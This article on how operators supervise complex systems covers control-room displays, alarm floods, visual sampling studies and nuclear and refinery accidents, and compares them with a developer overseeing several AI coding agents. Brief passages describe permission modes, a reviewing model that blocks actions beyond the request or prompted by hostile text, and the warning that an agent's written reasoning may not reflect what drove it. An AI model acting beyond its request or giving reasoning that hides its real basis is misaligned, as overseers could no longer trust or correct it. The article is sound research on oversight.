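# How people supervise complex systems that have too many controls to watch

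## What does an operator supervise, and when are there too many controls?

Supervisory control means starting, watching and adjusting a process that otherwise runs under automatic control. This is close to the definition in Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. Airline pilots do this while the autopilot is flying, as do crews in power station control rooms. The machine makes the constant small corrections, such as opening a valve a little further when the water in a tank runs low. The operator sets the system's goals, checks that it is meeting them, and intervenes when it is not.

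Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's job into five stages, which Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The Work Behind Delegation*. The supervisor plans (settles goals, limits and strategy), teaches (turns the plan into instructions for the machine), monitors the run, intervenes if it goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. After intervening, the supervisor often goes straight back to giving new instructions, and what they learn informs the next plan.

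While the process runs, the operator repeats a shorter cycle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power in the United States, describes how plant crews watch for changes, judge the situation, plan a response, and carry it out (*The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, 2002). If the water level in a boiler is falling, for example, the operator notices the trend, works out that a feed pump has slowed, decides to start the spare, starts it, and looks at the level again.

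Overseeing an AI system is basically the same task. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. They add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have enough control to do it. More information and more controls can therefore help the operator, but only up to a point, because each extra item takes up some of the same person's time.

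### A nuclear plant, and a desk with three AI agents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Site Visit #1* describes the control room of a nuclear plant outside the United States that had been running for about ten years. The room mixed computer screens with older hardware, and its computer system held over 1,100 displays. The main panels were arranged from left to right by plant system (turbine, boilers, reactor, emergency shutdown and so on), and each section had its own screens, alarm lights and switches. A console in front of the panels had four more screens. Operators called up a display by pressing a dedicated button or pointing a light pen at an item on the screen.

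The other operator is a software developer who supervises several AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. When told to fix a bug, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code explores the existing code, plans an approach, changes files and runs commands, mostly without further help. The developer can follow all this in the trace, the record of the agent's steps and reasoning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer has to keep up with the model's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its changing plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. They also warn that the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions.

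A permission prompt is a request for the developer to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it, and a permission mode determines which actions require a prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the built-in default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, a second AI model reviews the actions in the developer's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, the loosest of which lets almost everything run and is suitable only for isolated machines.

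*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case of a developer running several agents at once. The developer opens three Claude Code sessions in separate windows, one to build a user-facing feature, one to fix a server bug and one to write tests. The bug session stops with a question while the others carry on. When the feature session finishes, the developer reviews the result and also asks for a dark theme. Three sessions at a time was the most common arrangement among the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed.

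### Displays, controls, settings and requests

Both operators face displays, controls, settings and requests for a decision, and an excess of each does its own kind of damage.

A display shows the state of the system, such as a graph of reactor power, a diagram of pumps and pipes, or the trace scrolling through a terminal window. In a control room, displays overload the operator mainly because most of them are out of sight. Computer-based control rooms may have thousands of pages but room to show only a few, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the operator has to know that a page exists, remember where it is and judge it worth opening. A senior operator who trained others at the 1,100-display plant said that difficulties often began with people who did not know, or had forgotten, that the system could show a certain kind of information. The developer's three traces may all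 fit on one monitor, but the text scrolls faster than anyone can read it.

A control changes the system immediately. The plant had physical switches for motors, breakers and valves, and on-screen ("soft") controls for jobs such as adjusting reactor power. Too many controls cause trouble when the operator has to find the right one without operating its neighbour. Switches on a wall panel stay in one place, but on a screen operators can reach only a few controls at a time, and it is easier to mistake one display for another and operate the wrong equipment. The developer has few controls, mostly a text box and a way to stop the agent, but every window has its own set, and an instruction meant for one agent can go to another.

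A setting fixes how the system will behave later. An alarm setpoint, for example, is the value at which a reading stops counting as normal and raises an alarm. When a reading at the plant wavered around its setpoint and kept triggering the alarm, operators could raise the setpoint, but only with the shift supervisor's approval and a written record. A wrong setting goes unnoticed until the value matters. Having many settings makes this worse, because some override others. A Claude Code developer can choose the starting permission mode when launching the program or in any of several settings files, and a project's file overrides the developer's personal one. If none of these applies, the program uses its default, the value a setting has when nobody changes it. The word "default" in one of those files selects Manual mode, although the built-in default is now usually auto mode.

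Settings often put a system into a mode, a state in which the same input or event has a different effect than it would in another state. The plant's alarm system had two modes. In normal mode it presented every alarm. After a major event, such as an automatic shutdown, it switched itself to an "upset" mode that held back alarms carrying little information, though operators could still retrieve them. The same change in the plant could therefore produce a message in one mode and none in the other. In Claude Code's plan mode, where the agent may research and propose but not edit, Shift+Tab normally leaves the mode, but it approves the plan when a finished one is waiting for approval. Modes give operators more to keep track of, because the meaning of a display or control can depend on which mode is active.

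An operator chooses when to attend to displays, controls and settings, but not when requests for a decision arrive. These requests are either alarms or permission prompts, and both can arrive faster than a person can judge them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* of 2020 define an alarm as any part of the plant whose present state requires the staff's attention. At the visited plant, one screen listed alarms in the order they occurred. It became very difficult to use during startups and disturbances, because operators had to scroll through it and it did not group the alarms by function or severity.

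The plant keeps running even if nobody reads an alarm, so the danger is a missed fault. But an agent stops until someone answers its prompt, so hesitating delays the developer's work, and the quickest way to get the agent moving again is to approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### When the number is too large

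There is no fixed number above which an interface has too many items. "Too many" is a relation between four quantities: how many items there are, how fast they change, how long a fault in one of them can wait before it does harm, and how much time the operator has. A rough sum shows how they combine. Let *a* be the time it takes to find an item and take in its present state. Let *T* be the longest gap the operator can leave between two looks and still catch a fault in time to remedy it. Let *r* be the reading time that the item produces for every minute it runs. Each item then takes up a share *a/T + r* of one person's time. There are too many items when these shares add up to more than *A*, the share of the operator's time that is free for watching:

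$$\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i}{T_i} + r_i\right) > A$$

For a gauge, *r* is close to zero because usually only the current value matters. The speed of change still affects *T*, because the faster a reading can go from normal to dangerous, the more often somebody has to look.

If each look at one of the 1,100 displays takes ten seconds, one full round takes about three hours. The workload then depends on how often each display needs a look. A single operator could check every display once per 11-hour shift and have most of the shift left over, but checking every display each hour would take more than three people who did nothing else. In practice nobody made such rounds, and operators changed displays only some 20 to 25 times in 11 quiet hours. This was possible partly because automatic controls ran much of the plant and alarms reported deviations, so operators didn't have to check the alarmed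 items routinely but might have to respond to them.

The answer is different for a trace. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). An adult reads prose at about 5.3 tokens a second, so *r* is between 6 and 9 while an agent is writing, and even one agent is too many for someone who means to read everything. Long and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words for one task, which takes about 13 minutes to read. Agents pause while tests run, which lowers the average over an hour, but code takes longer to read than prose. For a developer who only needs to notice that an agent has stopped to ask something, *r* is almost zero, and a glance every few minutes is enough for three windows or ten. Whether three agents are too many depends on which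 faults the developer has to catch.

The sum is crude because it leaves out the time spent switching between items and treats the items as unrelated, although one overview page can replace dozens of detailed ones. It also holds *a* fixed, although *a* shrinks with practice. Putting more data on each page reduces searching, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that displays which looked crowded at first could become well liked and effective as operators gained experience. A high count of pages, or of items on a page, is therefore weak evidence that an interface is unworkable.

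### What counts as normal

The plant's engineers know most of its normal states in advance. They can write down the range in which a pressure should lie, set an alarm at its edge, and decide years ahead which alarms will carry little information after a shutdown. They can't foresee everything, and the NRC's researchers wanted some displays to serve situations that designers had not anticipated. Still, on most days, most readings already have a defined acceptable range.

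Nobody can do this as fully for a general-purpose agent. Its makers want it to handle tasks they have not thought of, so, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, no one can list all its possible action sequences and failures. Its output, such as a long text or a piece of code, often has no single correct version to check against. Manual mode therefore sorts actions by type. It prompts the user before a file edit, sensible or foolish, but not when the agent reads the wrong file and misunderstands the job, because reading needs no permission. Auto mode is closer to a setpoint. The reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the developer's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. But it checks whether an action is allowable, not whether the work is any good, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

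So the developer has to do more of the judging, and do it later. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own tasks, then asked them to draw how they supervised. Sheridan's five stages became seven: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets, which means turning recurring guidance into material that later sessions can reuse. Sheridan's scheme had no separate stage for reviewing finished work, but these developers needed one, which fits a job where the right result may become clear only once there is something to look at.

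## How do people watch more screens than they can look at?

A person can read only one dial or one line of text at a time, so an operator with many instruments looks at them one after another and relies on memory for the rest. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call each look a sample. Monitoring can then be seen as a scheduling problem, in which the operator decides which source to look at next and how long the others can wait.

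In the 1960s, John Senders, one of the first to study the problem experimentally, calculated how often a person needs to look at an instrument. He started from the Nyquist–Shannon theorem in communication engineering. By this theorem, a continuous signal can be rebuilt from separate readings if they come at least twice as often as its fastest oscillation. An observer therefore needs at least 2*W* looks per second, where the bandwidth *W* is the highest frequency in the signal. A pointer whose fastest swing back and forth takes ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz (cycles per second), so anyone tracking it has to look at least every five seconds.

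*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this on five undergraduates. For an hour a day over 30 days, the students watched four dials whose pointers moved unpredictably at different speeds, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a film camera recorded their eyes. The number of looks per second at a dial rose almost linearly with its bandwidth *W*, following 0.05 + 2.44*W*, which is slightly more than the theorem requires.

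With six dials and five high-school students, the line was just as straight but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61*W*. The students looked at slow dials more often than the theorem requires and at fast dials less often. For the slowest dial (0.03 hertz), the theorem requires a look about every 17 seconds, and the fitted line gives one every five. For the fastest (0.48 hertz), it requires nearly one look per second, and the students looked about half that often. They may have forgotten where the slow pointers stood and gone back to check. Another possible explanation is that a person who sees a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks, but that doesn't explain why the same reasoning failed with four dials.

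Eisma and his co-authors repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and again found a slope of a little over 0.6. They also recorded the pointers and the students' eye movements in sync, which Senders's equipment could not do. Whether the students looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed at that moment, not on a fixed schedule. Their looking matched the theorem more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen than when they were at the edges.

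People presumably notice from the corner of the eye that a dial is moving fast, before they look at it directly. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, had 33 students do the task both in full view and through a circular window that followed their gaze. The window was slightly larger than one dial, and everything outside it was plain grey. Without peripheral vision, the students no longer spread their attention effectively across the dials. The window is a rough laboratory equivalent of a computer screen that shows one page at a time.

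Christopher Wickens and colleagues later combined these influences in one model, called SEEV after its four parts. Salience is how much something stands out from its background. Effort is how far the eyes and head must travel to reach it. Expectancy is how often the viewer expects something to happen there, which is Senders's bandwidth. Value is how much it matters not to miss it. Senders's dials all counted equally, so his experiments didn't test the effect of value, which matters a great deal in a control room. In an earlier model by Thomas Sheridan, an operator on the ideal schedule can go longer without checking a source if it changes slowly, if missing an event there does little harm, if the other work is important, and if they reliably remember the last reading.

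People roughly follow these rules. In a study by Seidler and Wickens, pilots had two screens, one of which they could use either to keep an altitude reading in view or to help look up and combine other information. Their choice shifted with the importance of the two tasks, as Sheridan's model predicts, but they tended to keep the altitude displayed even when it changed so slowly that they hardly needed it.

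Tulga and Sheridan (1980) gave people more tasks than they could finish and found that they picked the ones with the best immediate payoff, much as an ideal scheduler would. The researchers also proposed that people then feel less overloaded, even though the load is still growing, because they are attending to a smaller part of the situation. If the researchers are right, an operator's own sense of coping is a poor guide to how much is going unwatched.

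### A round of twelve screens

Suppose an operator has twelve screens and needs 30 seconds to take in each one. A full round lasts six minutes. Now suppose a fault appears on one screen at a random moment, stays visible for two minutes and then disappears, perhaps because a newer message pushes it off the page. The operator's next look at that screen comes within the two minutes about one time in three:

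$$p \approx \frac{D}{N \times a} = \frac{2}{12 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Here *D* is how long the fault stays visible, *N* the number of screens and *a* the time each one takes, all in minutes. (If the operator is sure to notice a fault that appears in the middle of a look, the chance rises to five in twelve.)

Checking the screens in strict rotation is a poor strategy if some produce more faults than others. Suppose four of the twelve produce 60% of the faults. An operator who checks only those four can get through them in two minutes, and so catches every two-minute fault on them. That is 60% of all faults instead of 33%, for the same effort. But the operator misses every fault on the other eight screens, and nothing on the four indicates those faults. The more an operator knows about where faults usually occur, the more sense it makes to ignore the other screens, and the more surprising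 a fault there will be.

The 30 seconds may be optimistic if the operator has to call up each screen before reading it. Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, timed reactor operators starting up a turbine in simulators. When the written procedure explicitly told operators on a digital interface to go to a display, that step took 29.67 seconds on average, with wide variation. If the operator in the example takes half a minute to call up each screen and another half-minute to read it, the round lasts twelve minutes and the chance of catching the fault drops to one in six. Ulrich and Boring's digital operators had only a short training session, so practised crews may be much faster.

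An AI agent's trace is harder to sample than a dial, because reading the last line isn't enough to catch up. A developer who comes back after five minutes has to read back through the earlier lines to find out what happened.

### The keyhole

In older control rooms, operators "walk the boards" to check the instruments. They can often see from across the room that something is out of line, and over the years they learn to find a gauge without thinking about it. Screens show only a small part of the plant at a time, and operators have to call up the rest. David Woods and colleagues called this narrow view the keyhole effect, because it is like looking at a room through a keyhole.

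Fetching displays is part of interface management, the work done on the interface rather than the plant. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002), who studied it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, identify five kinds: setting up a workstation, navigating to a display, arranging what is on the screen, asking the system about itself (for instance, where the current page belongs), and building shortcuts to speed up these tasks.

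At the second nuclear plant in the study, operators ran the process from compact consoles with thousands of display pages and a small number of screens. To change one setting, an operator had to open a display containing the right variable, select it, open another display with an entry field, type the value, confirm it, and then watch the result, possibly on yet another page. On a panel, the operator would have turned a switch. During one simulation there, an operator got lost in the displays for about 20 minutes. A supervisor came over to help, and the two tried to explain the readings without noticing that they were looking at the wrong display.

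Interruptions are also harder to recover from on screens than at a panel, where people can remember where they were standing. At a chemical plant that O'Hara and colleagues visited, handling an interruption often meant replacing the pages on the screen, and afterwards operators sometimes could not recall which task they had dropped.

Interface work competes with the work of running the plant because both need the eyes, the hands on the same mouse or keyboard, and working memory, the small store of what people are thinking about at the moment. Similarly, a driver can talk to a passenger more easily than tune a radio, because talking leaves the eyes and hands free. The two jobs can even use the same gesture, since clicking on a picture of a pump may start the pump or open a page about it.

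### Two ways to lose track of the plant

O'Hara and colleagues derive two effects from this competition, using a distinction that Norman and Bobrow drew in 1975. Performance is resource-limited when more attention would improve it, and data-limited when more attention wouldn't help because the information isn't there.

In the resource-limited effect, interface work takes the operator's attention away from the plant, so they control it less well. While they are searching for a page, nobody is watching the pressure. In the data-limited effect, the operator skips interface work to concentrate on the plant, and so controls it using only what is already on the screens. Studying those screens more carefully can't supply a missing reading, even if it is one click away.

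There is fairly good laboratory evidence that having to manage displays makes people perform worse. Hsu and Shen (1992) had 30 engineers monitor a simulated factory floor and decide where to send resources, using two monitors, windows side by side, or overlapping windows. The overlapping windows kept the information closest together but needed the most handling, and the people using them were the slowest and least accurate, by about 8 to 12%. Their lower accuracy suggests that rearranging windows interfered with their thinking and didn't only take time. Seidler and Wickens found something similar when people had to combine figures from two pages. With one screen, people paused longer at each choice of route and more often had to remind themselves where they were going. A second screen removed these problems because they could keep the first figure in view.

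In the most realistic case, Elm and Woods (1985) watched people try to follow emergency procedures that designers had moved from paper to a network of linked computer pages. The participants were experienced plant operators, writers of the paper procedures, and experts in the software. Members of all three groups got lost. Some had correctly diagnosed the simulated accident and knew what to do about it, but still could not find the page with the steps.

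### Operators who stopped looking

O'Hara and colleagues expected the first effect to be the main problem but were more struck by the second. Some of the evidence comes from their visit to the plant with over 1,100 displays. Operators there changed displays 20 to 25 times in a quiet shift and 50 to 60 times in a busy one. Even if each of 60 changes had brought up a different display, the operators would have seen about one display in eighteen.

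These numbers show how little of the system operators use in a shift, but they are weak evidence that pressure makes operators stop looking. They are estimates that staff gave in an interview, not counts, and they go up on busy shifts. This plant also still had its wall of switches and alarm lights, so an operator who left the screens alone still had another source of information. The NRC account of the visit shows that most of the experienced operators had a preferred set of displays, which they called up at the start of the shift and usually left in place until they needed something else. They also prepared displays ahead of time. Before a small change in reactor power, for example, they brought up the graphs they would need and adjusted the scales to fit the lower values to come.

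Vicente, Mumaw and Roth (1997) saw the same habit at a more computerised plant. Operators there could choose where each display went, which variables appeared together, whether each was shown as a graph, a bar or a number, and over what range and period. They could change any of this at any time. They mostly ignored these options and left up a set of displays that gave a good overview, partly at the expense of more detailed views. They felt that paging through displays got in the way of understanding the state of the plant.

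Neither of these observations was made during an emergency. Emilie Roth and John O'Hara came closer by watching five professional crews handle simulated plant disturbances in training, after their plant had added computerised alarms, procedures and displays to a conventional control room. The operators chose a set of graphs at the beginning, filled the screens with windows, and rarely changed a display or called up a new one once a scenario had started. They said they did not have time to set up a graph in a fast-moving emergency, and they wanted ready-made ones that would appear with a single click. In a separate NRC experiment on alarm displays, some operators stopped scrolling through the alarm list when they got busy.

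*Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (Roth and O'Hara, 2002) reports that the new equipment supported the crews' work, lowered their workload and was popular. Supervisors could read plant data themselves instead of asking the operators at the boards, so those operators could monitor more widely. A crew can therefore benefit from a new system without using most of its flexibility, at least when the old panels are still in place.

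Something similar happens in hospitals. Cook, Woods and Howie (1990) studied physicians in anaesthesia who had received a new computerised patient monitor that could show different variables in different windows. The physicians arranged the windows to show as many related variables as possible at once, then kept that layout instead of changing it as the need arose. The monitor also rearranged its screen automatically according to which sensors were connected, so some users plugged in dummy modules that carried no data to get the layout they wanted.

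Reluctance to move between displays can do harm. At one of the chemical plants, an operator received a series of alarms, apparently took them for nuisances, and did not open the pages that would have explained them. The alarms were early signs of a serious failure that spread from one part of the plant to the next, and an operator on the following shift discovered it. Some operators at these plants waited for alarms before they interacted with the process at all, which management discouraged. Operators were commonly reluctant to move between displays even when work was slack, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation.

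Limited screen space can hide a fault even when operators are willing to look for it. In 1984, operators at a gas-cooled reactor outside the United States missed warnings of high temperature in two fuel channels. Their alarms appeared as lines of text on two screens, about 24 lines to a page, with no separate alarm lights. So many older alarms were still active that the important messages seem to have scrolled out of sight before anyone read them. Half an hour later, a computer scan showed the abnormal temperatures, and the staff shut the reactor down manually. The plant later rebuilt and enlarged its interface.

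### Flexibility that goes unused when it is needed

Designers give operators hundreds or thousands of displays, assuming the operators will call up the right ones for each problem. This flexibility should help most with unusual problems, which no fixed panel was built for. But operators are also busiest during unusual problems, and they respond by no longer calling up displays, which O'Hara and colleagues describe as a paradox.

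Opening another page immediately takes time and attention and may push something useful off the screen, while its benefit is unknown until it is open. An operator who already has a plausible explanation of what is wrong will usually decide that searching further isn't worth it, and most of the time they are right. When the explanation is mistaken, the evidence that would correct it is on one of the pages they didn't open. With the twelve screens, the operator chose the four most productive ones at the start of the shift, with ordinary faults in mind, and has no time to choose again.

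Operators also have good reasons to keep a fixed arrangement. When a reading is always in the same place, a practised person finds it with hardly any thought. Moving displays around can also be dangerous. Moray (1992) describes tests of a control console for a ship with two engines. The controls for the port engine were on the left, those for the starboard engine were on the right, and above them were three screens that could each show either engine. During a simulated fault, a sailor put a page about one engine on the screen above the other engine's controls, then tried to shut that engine down with the controls directly below the screen. The sailor worked the wrong engine's controls for nearly half a minute, then suggested that the simulator was broken. At sea, the ship would have gone into a hard turn at high speed.

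Operators can do the interface work in advance or hand it over to a program or another person. They already do it in advance when they can see trouble coming. O'Hara and colleagues suggest that a system could bring up a set of displays suited to the plant's condition, and staff at the chemical plants said that in an upset they needed at least one more person at the console, for the extra "hands and eyes". Both ideas depend on a person or program knowing which displays the situation calls for.

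### How much the findings can bear

O'Hara and colleagues call the "paucity of hard data" their most significant finding about research on real work. They found very few studies in which skilled people had to run a complex system and manage its interface at the same time. Such studies are difficult because the interference only shows when the workload is high, and nobody can put a working reactor into an emergency to measure it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from observation, interviews, and incidents that plant staff or consultants recalled. Observations in power plants, chemical plants and operating theatres consistently show that operators settle on a few displays, but nobody measured how often this makes them miss a fault they would otherwise have caught.

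The link to safety is weaker still. Four specialists (in interface design, plant operations, risk assessment and safety analysis) considered an imaginary plant that replaced a conventional control room with computerised displays, procedures and controls. They answered seven questions about whether the change was likely to make things worse. They thought it likely to raise the probability and the consequences of accidents and equipment failures that plants already plan for, but unlikely to create new kinds. Under the rules of the exercise, one "likely" was enough to label the change potentially significant for safety. The specialists gave informed opinions about a plausible risk but did not estimate its size.

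More recent timing data have not settled whether screens are worse than panels. Ulrich and Boring compared 253 timed steps on imitation analogue panels with 179 on a digital interface and found the digital steps slower overall. Finding information, for example, took longer, but making decisions did not. However, the two sets of data came from separate studies at similar but different plants, and the operators knew the analogue layout far better. Ulrich and Boring call the result inconclusive, note that slower steps are not necessarily less reliable, and recommend continuing with digital interfaces.

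O'Hara and colleagues also could not say which features of an interface cause the loss. The cause might be the way the displays are organised, the menus, the navigation aids, the mouse, or simply the lack of screen space. There is some direct evidence for screen space. A second screen removed the added difficulty of combining two pages in Seidler and Wickens's experiment, and operators ask for more screens themselves. At one chemical plant, where each console had eight screens and managers planned to go to ten, a senior operator wanted fourteen, so that some could show the key displays permanently while others were free for searching. O'Hara and colleagues found no practical guidance on how many screens a given set of displays requires. In their experience, designers usually fix the number long before anyone has decided what the displays will contain, often based on the size of the console.

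## What goes wrong when alarms and modes multiply?

An operator who keeps only a few displays open depends on alarms to point to trouble elsewhere. This works when alarms come one at a time, but in a serious disturbance they come as an alarm flood, faster than the operator can read and act on them. Modes cause a different kind of error. The operator may notice every signal and find the right control, yet misjudge what it will do because the system isn't in the mode they think it is. The two problems are connected because a common remedy for floods adds modes to the alarm system.

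### Why one fault sets off many alarms

After lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, all the alarm lights came on and were "absolutely no help at all", according to a mission controller quoted in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998).

An alarm compares one reading with one limit, but a single fault usually moves many readings. Suppose a pump stops. The pump's alarm comes on, then an alarm for low flow in the pipe, then one for low level in the tank that the pipe feeds, then another when that level falls past a second, lower limit. If the protection system then shuts down the plant, many more readings leave their usual range, because engineers chose the limits for a running plant. All of these alarms are correct, but nearly all of them follow from something the operator already knows.

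Other alarms come on without a fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes limits set so close to normal that ordinary drift crosses them, low-pressure alarms that come on during every startup, and messages that only record a change of status. Computers also made alarms easier to add. On an old panel, each new alarm needed a lamp, wiring and a free space on the wall, while on a computer an engineer only has to enter a limit.

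Tight alarm limits give early warning, but they also cause false alarms, which change how operators respond. Suppose an alarm goes off 51 times a month, once for a real fault and 50 times because the reading wobbled. An operator who always assumes it is false will be right 50 times. Most operators therefore check other instruments before they act, which is sensible but takes time. Sorkin and colleagues (1985) treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors in a row, and showed that the best setting for the alarm alone may not be the best for the pair.

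### Lists, tiles and the rate of alarms

The simplest alarm display lists alarms in the order they occur, adding a line for each new one. Operators like these lists for working out how an event began and developed, but they can't read them fast enough during an alarm flood. At five seconds a line, 100 alarms take more than eight minutes to read, and more arrive in the meantime. New messages also push older ones off the page, as seems to have happened at the gas-cooled reactor in 1984.

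The order of the alarm list can also mislead operators. Alarms appear in the order the plant crossed their limits, which depends partly on how tightly engineers set each limit. If the flow alarm has a tight limit and the pump's fault detector reacts slowly, "low flow" is listed before the pump failure that caused it.

Older control rooms use alarm tiles, which are labelled windows in fixed positions that light up when their alarms are active. A practised operator can recognise a tile by its position without reading it, and can see several at once as a pattern. Kragt (1984) gave 24 trainee chemical operators a simulated process with either tiles or a running list of text. They did worse with the list, and the gap widened as alarms came faster. But a modern plant may have thousands of alarms, too many for a wall of tiles, and a newly lit tile is hard to spot when most of the wall is already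 lit. New reactor designs will probably have fully digital control rooms, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), so any tiles there will be drawn on a screen and share its space with other displays.

Earlier versions of a widely used guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, judged ten alarms in ten minutes "very likely to be unacceptable", according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. In a test described in the same article, students performed almost equally well at rates from one to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20 they did significantly worse, though a display that grouped alarms by priority improved their performance by about 40%. The researchers then tested refinery operators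 and pipeline controllers for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*.

A rate is only a rough guide, because alarms differ so much in the work they cause. The tests used the mix that EEMUA and the International Society of Automation (ISA) suggest, with 5% of alarms at high priority, 15% at medium and 80% at low. If a low-priority alarm takes ten seconds and any other takes four minutes, ten alarms in that mix take a little over nine minutes, so an operator can just about handle them in ten. That calculation no longer applies if all ten come from one unfamiliar fault and have to be understood together. The students in the tests answered separate alarms, so their results don't show that ten alarms in ten minutes are safe in an upset.

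### Four ways to thin out a flood

Designers can rank alarms by priority, usually with colour and sound. They can group them by plant system, so that the operator sees at once that the trouble is in the cooling water, for example. They can also suppress the less useful alarms, which then appear only on request, or filter them, which removes them altogether.

The computer applies rules to decide which alarms are less useful. It may drop a low-pressure alarm during startup, drop "high level" once "very high level" is active, or show the alarm for a failed pump but not the one for the low flow it causes. Rules can also create alarms when an expected event doesn't happen. For example, the computer can report that the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, didn't all reach the bottom within a set time after a shutdown. This adds an alarm but saves the operator from checking a long list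 of normal events.

Early tests of alarm filtering and prioritization gave mixed results. Baker and colleagues (1985) had seven two-person crews handle simulated disturbances. The crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, when many alarms were already active. Filtering out about half the alarms made little difference. Fujita (1988, 1989) tested nine crews on a system that marked alarms in red, yellow or green and put fewer of them in the top class. The crews identified the initial fault no faster, but in three of four scenarios they noticed a second fault sooner. That gain is useful because a crew absorbed in one problem easily misses the next.

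### Six crews in a Norwegian simulator

These studies often changed several features at once, so nobody could tell which one had helped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore ran an experiment that varied them separately. Six crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, worked in a full simulator at Halden in Norway. The operators averaged about ten years of control-room experience and practiced on the simulator for at least two days before the tests.

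Each crew went through 16 scenarios of 30 to 45 minutes, one simple and one complex for each of eight alarm designs, which made 96 trials. The displays came in three formats:

- tiles for all alarms, drawn on screens
- a smaller set of tiles for the key alarms, with a message list for the rest
- alarms built into the diagrams of pumps and pipes that the operators used to run the plant

The researchers also varied how many alarms the computer filtered out. It filtered out none, only nuisance alarms (about half of the total), or both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three quarters). It either moved these alarms to a separate low-priority screen or hid them until an operator called them up.

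The crews detected every disturbance and handled it well under every design. An index of how well they ran the plant did not differ significantly between designs. There were some small effects on workload and on the operators' tasks, and most depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers ran many statistical tests with a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), so a few of these effects were probably due to chance.

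The operators' opinions differed much more. Eight of the 12 gave their top ranking to tiles for the key alarms combined with a list. All 12 ranked the unthinned alarms last, and ten preferred the strongest thinning. They said the lists took too long to read when many alarms were active, and several said that lists "did not work" then. Most stopped scrolling when the work got heavy and turned to the tiles or the diagrams. One operator thought tiles were old-fashioned at the start but wanted them for the key alarms by the end.

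Operators said afterwards that they abandon the list when they are busy, but no measurement showed that this harmed them. The researchers think operators could compensate because the simulator offered plenty of other information and none of the designs was bad. The experiment left out a display with only a message list because earlier studies had already found it unacceptable. Because it compared only good designs, it can't show how much a poor one would harm a crew that has nowhere else to look.

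### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control room light suggested the valve was closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The crew believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

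The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes and that the operators had difficulty telling the important ones from the rest. A separate inquiry led by Mitchell Rogovin found that the alarms were placed almost at random, with some important ones out of the operators' direct view. Important alarms sounded the same as minor ones, and one button silenced every sound and stopped every flashing light. An operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The commission also blamed poor training, unclear procedures and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents, so the alarms alone don't explain the accident.

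The refinery explosion at Milford Haven in Wales shows a similar mixture. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the one that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a valve at the outlet of a vessel was closed while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, filled the vessel and escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which wasn't built to take it. About five hours after the trouble began, the pipe failed and released a cloud of some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

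The HSE lists too many alarms, which made the operators' response less effective, and screens that gave no overview of the process. It also lists inadequate maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

At both sites the control room showed the wrong position for a valve. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the display, but they might have given the operators time to notice that other readings, such as a tank that kept filling, did not fit it.

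### Does hindsight make the signal look obvious?

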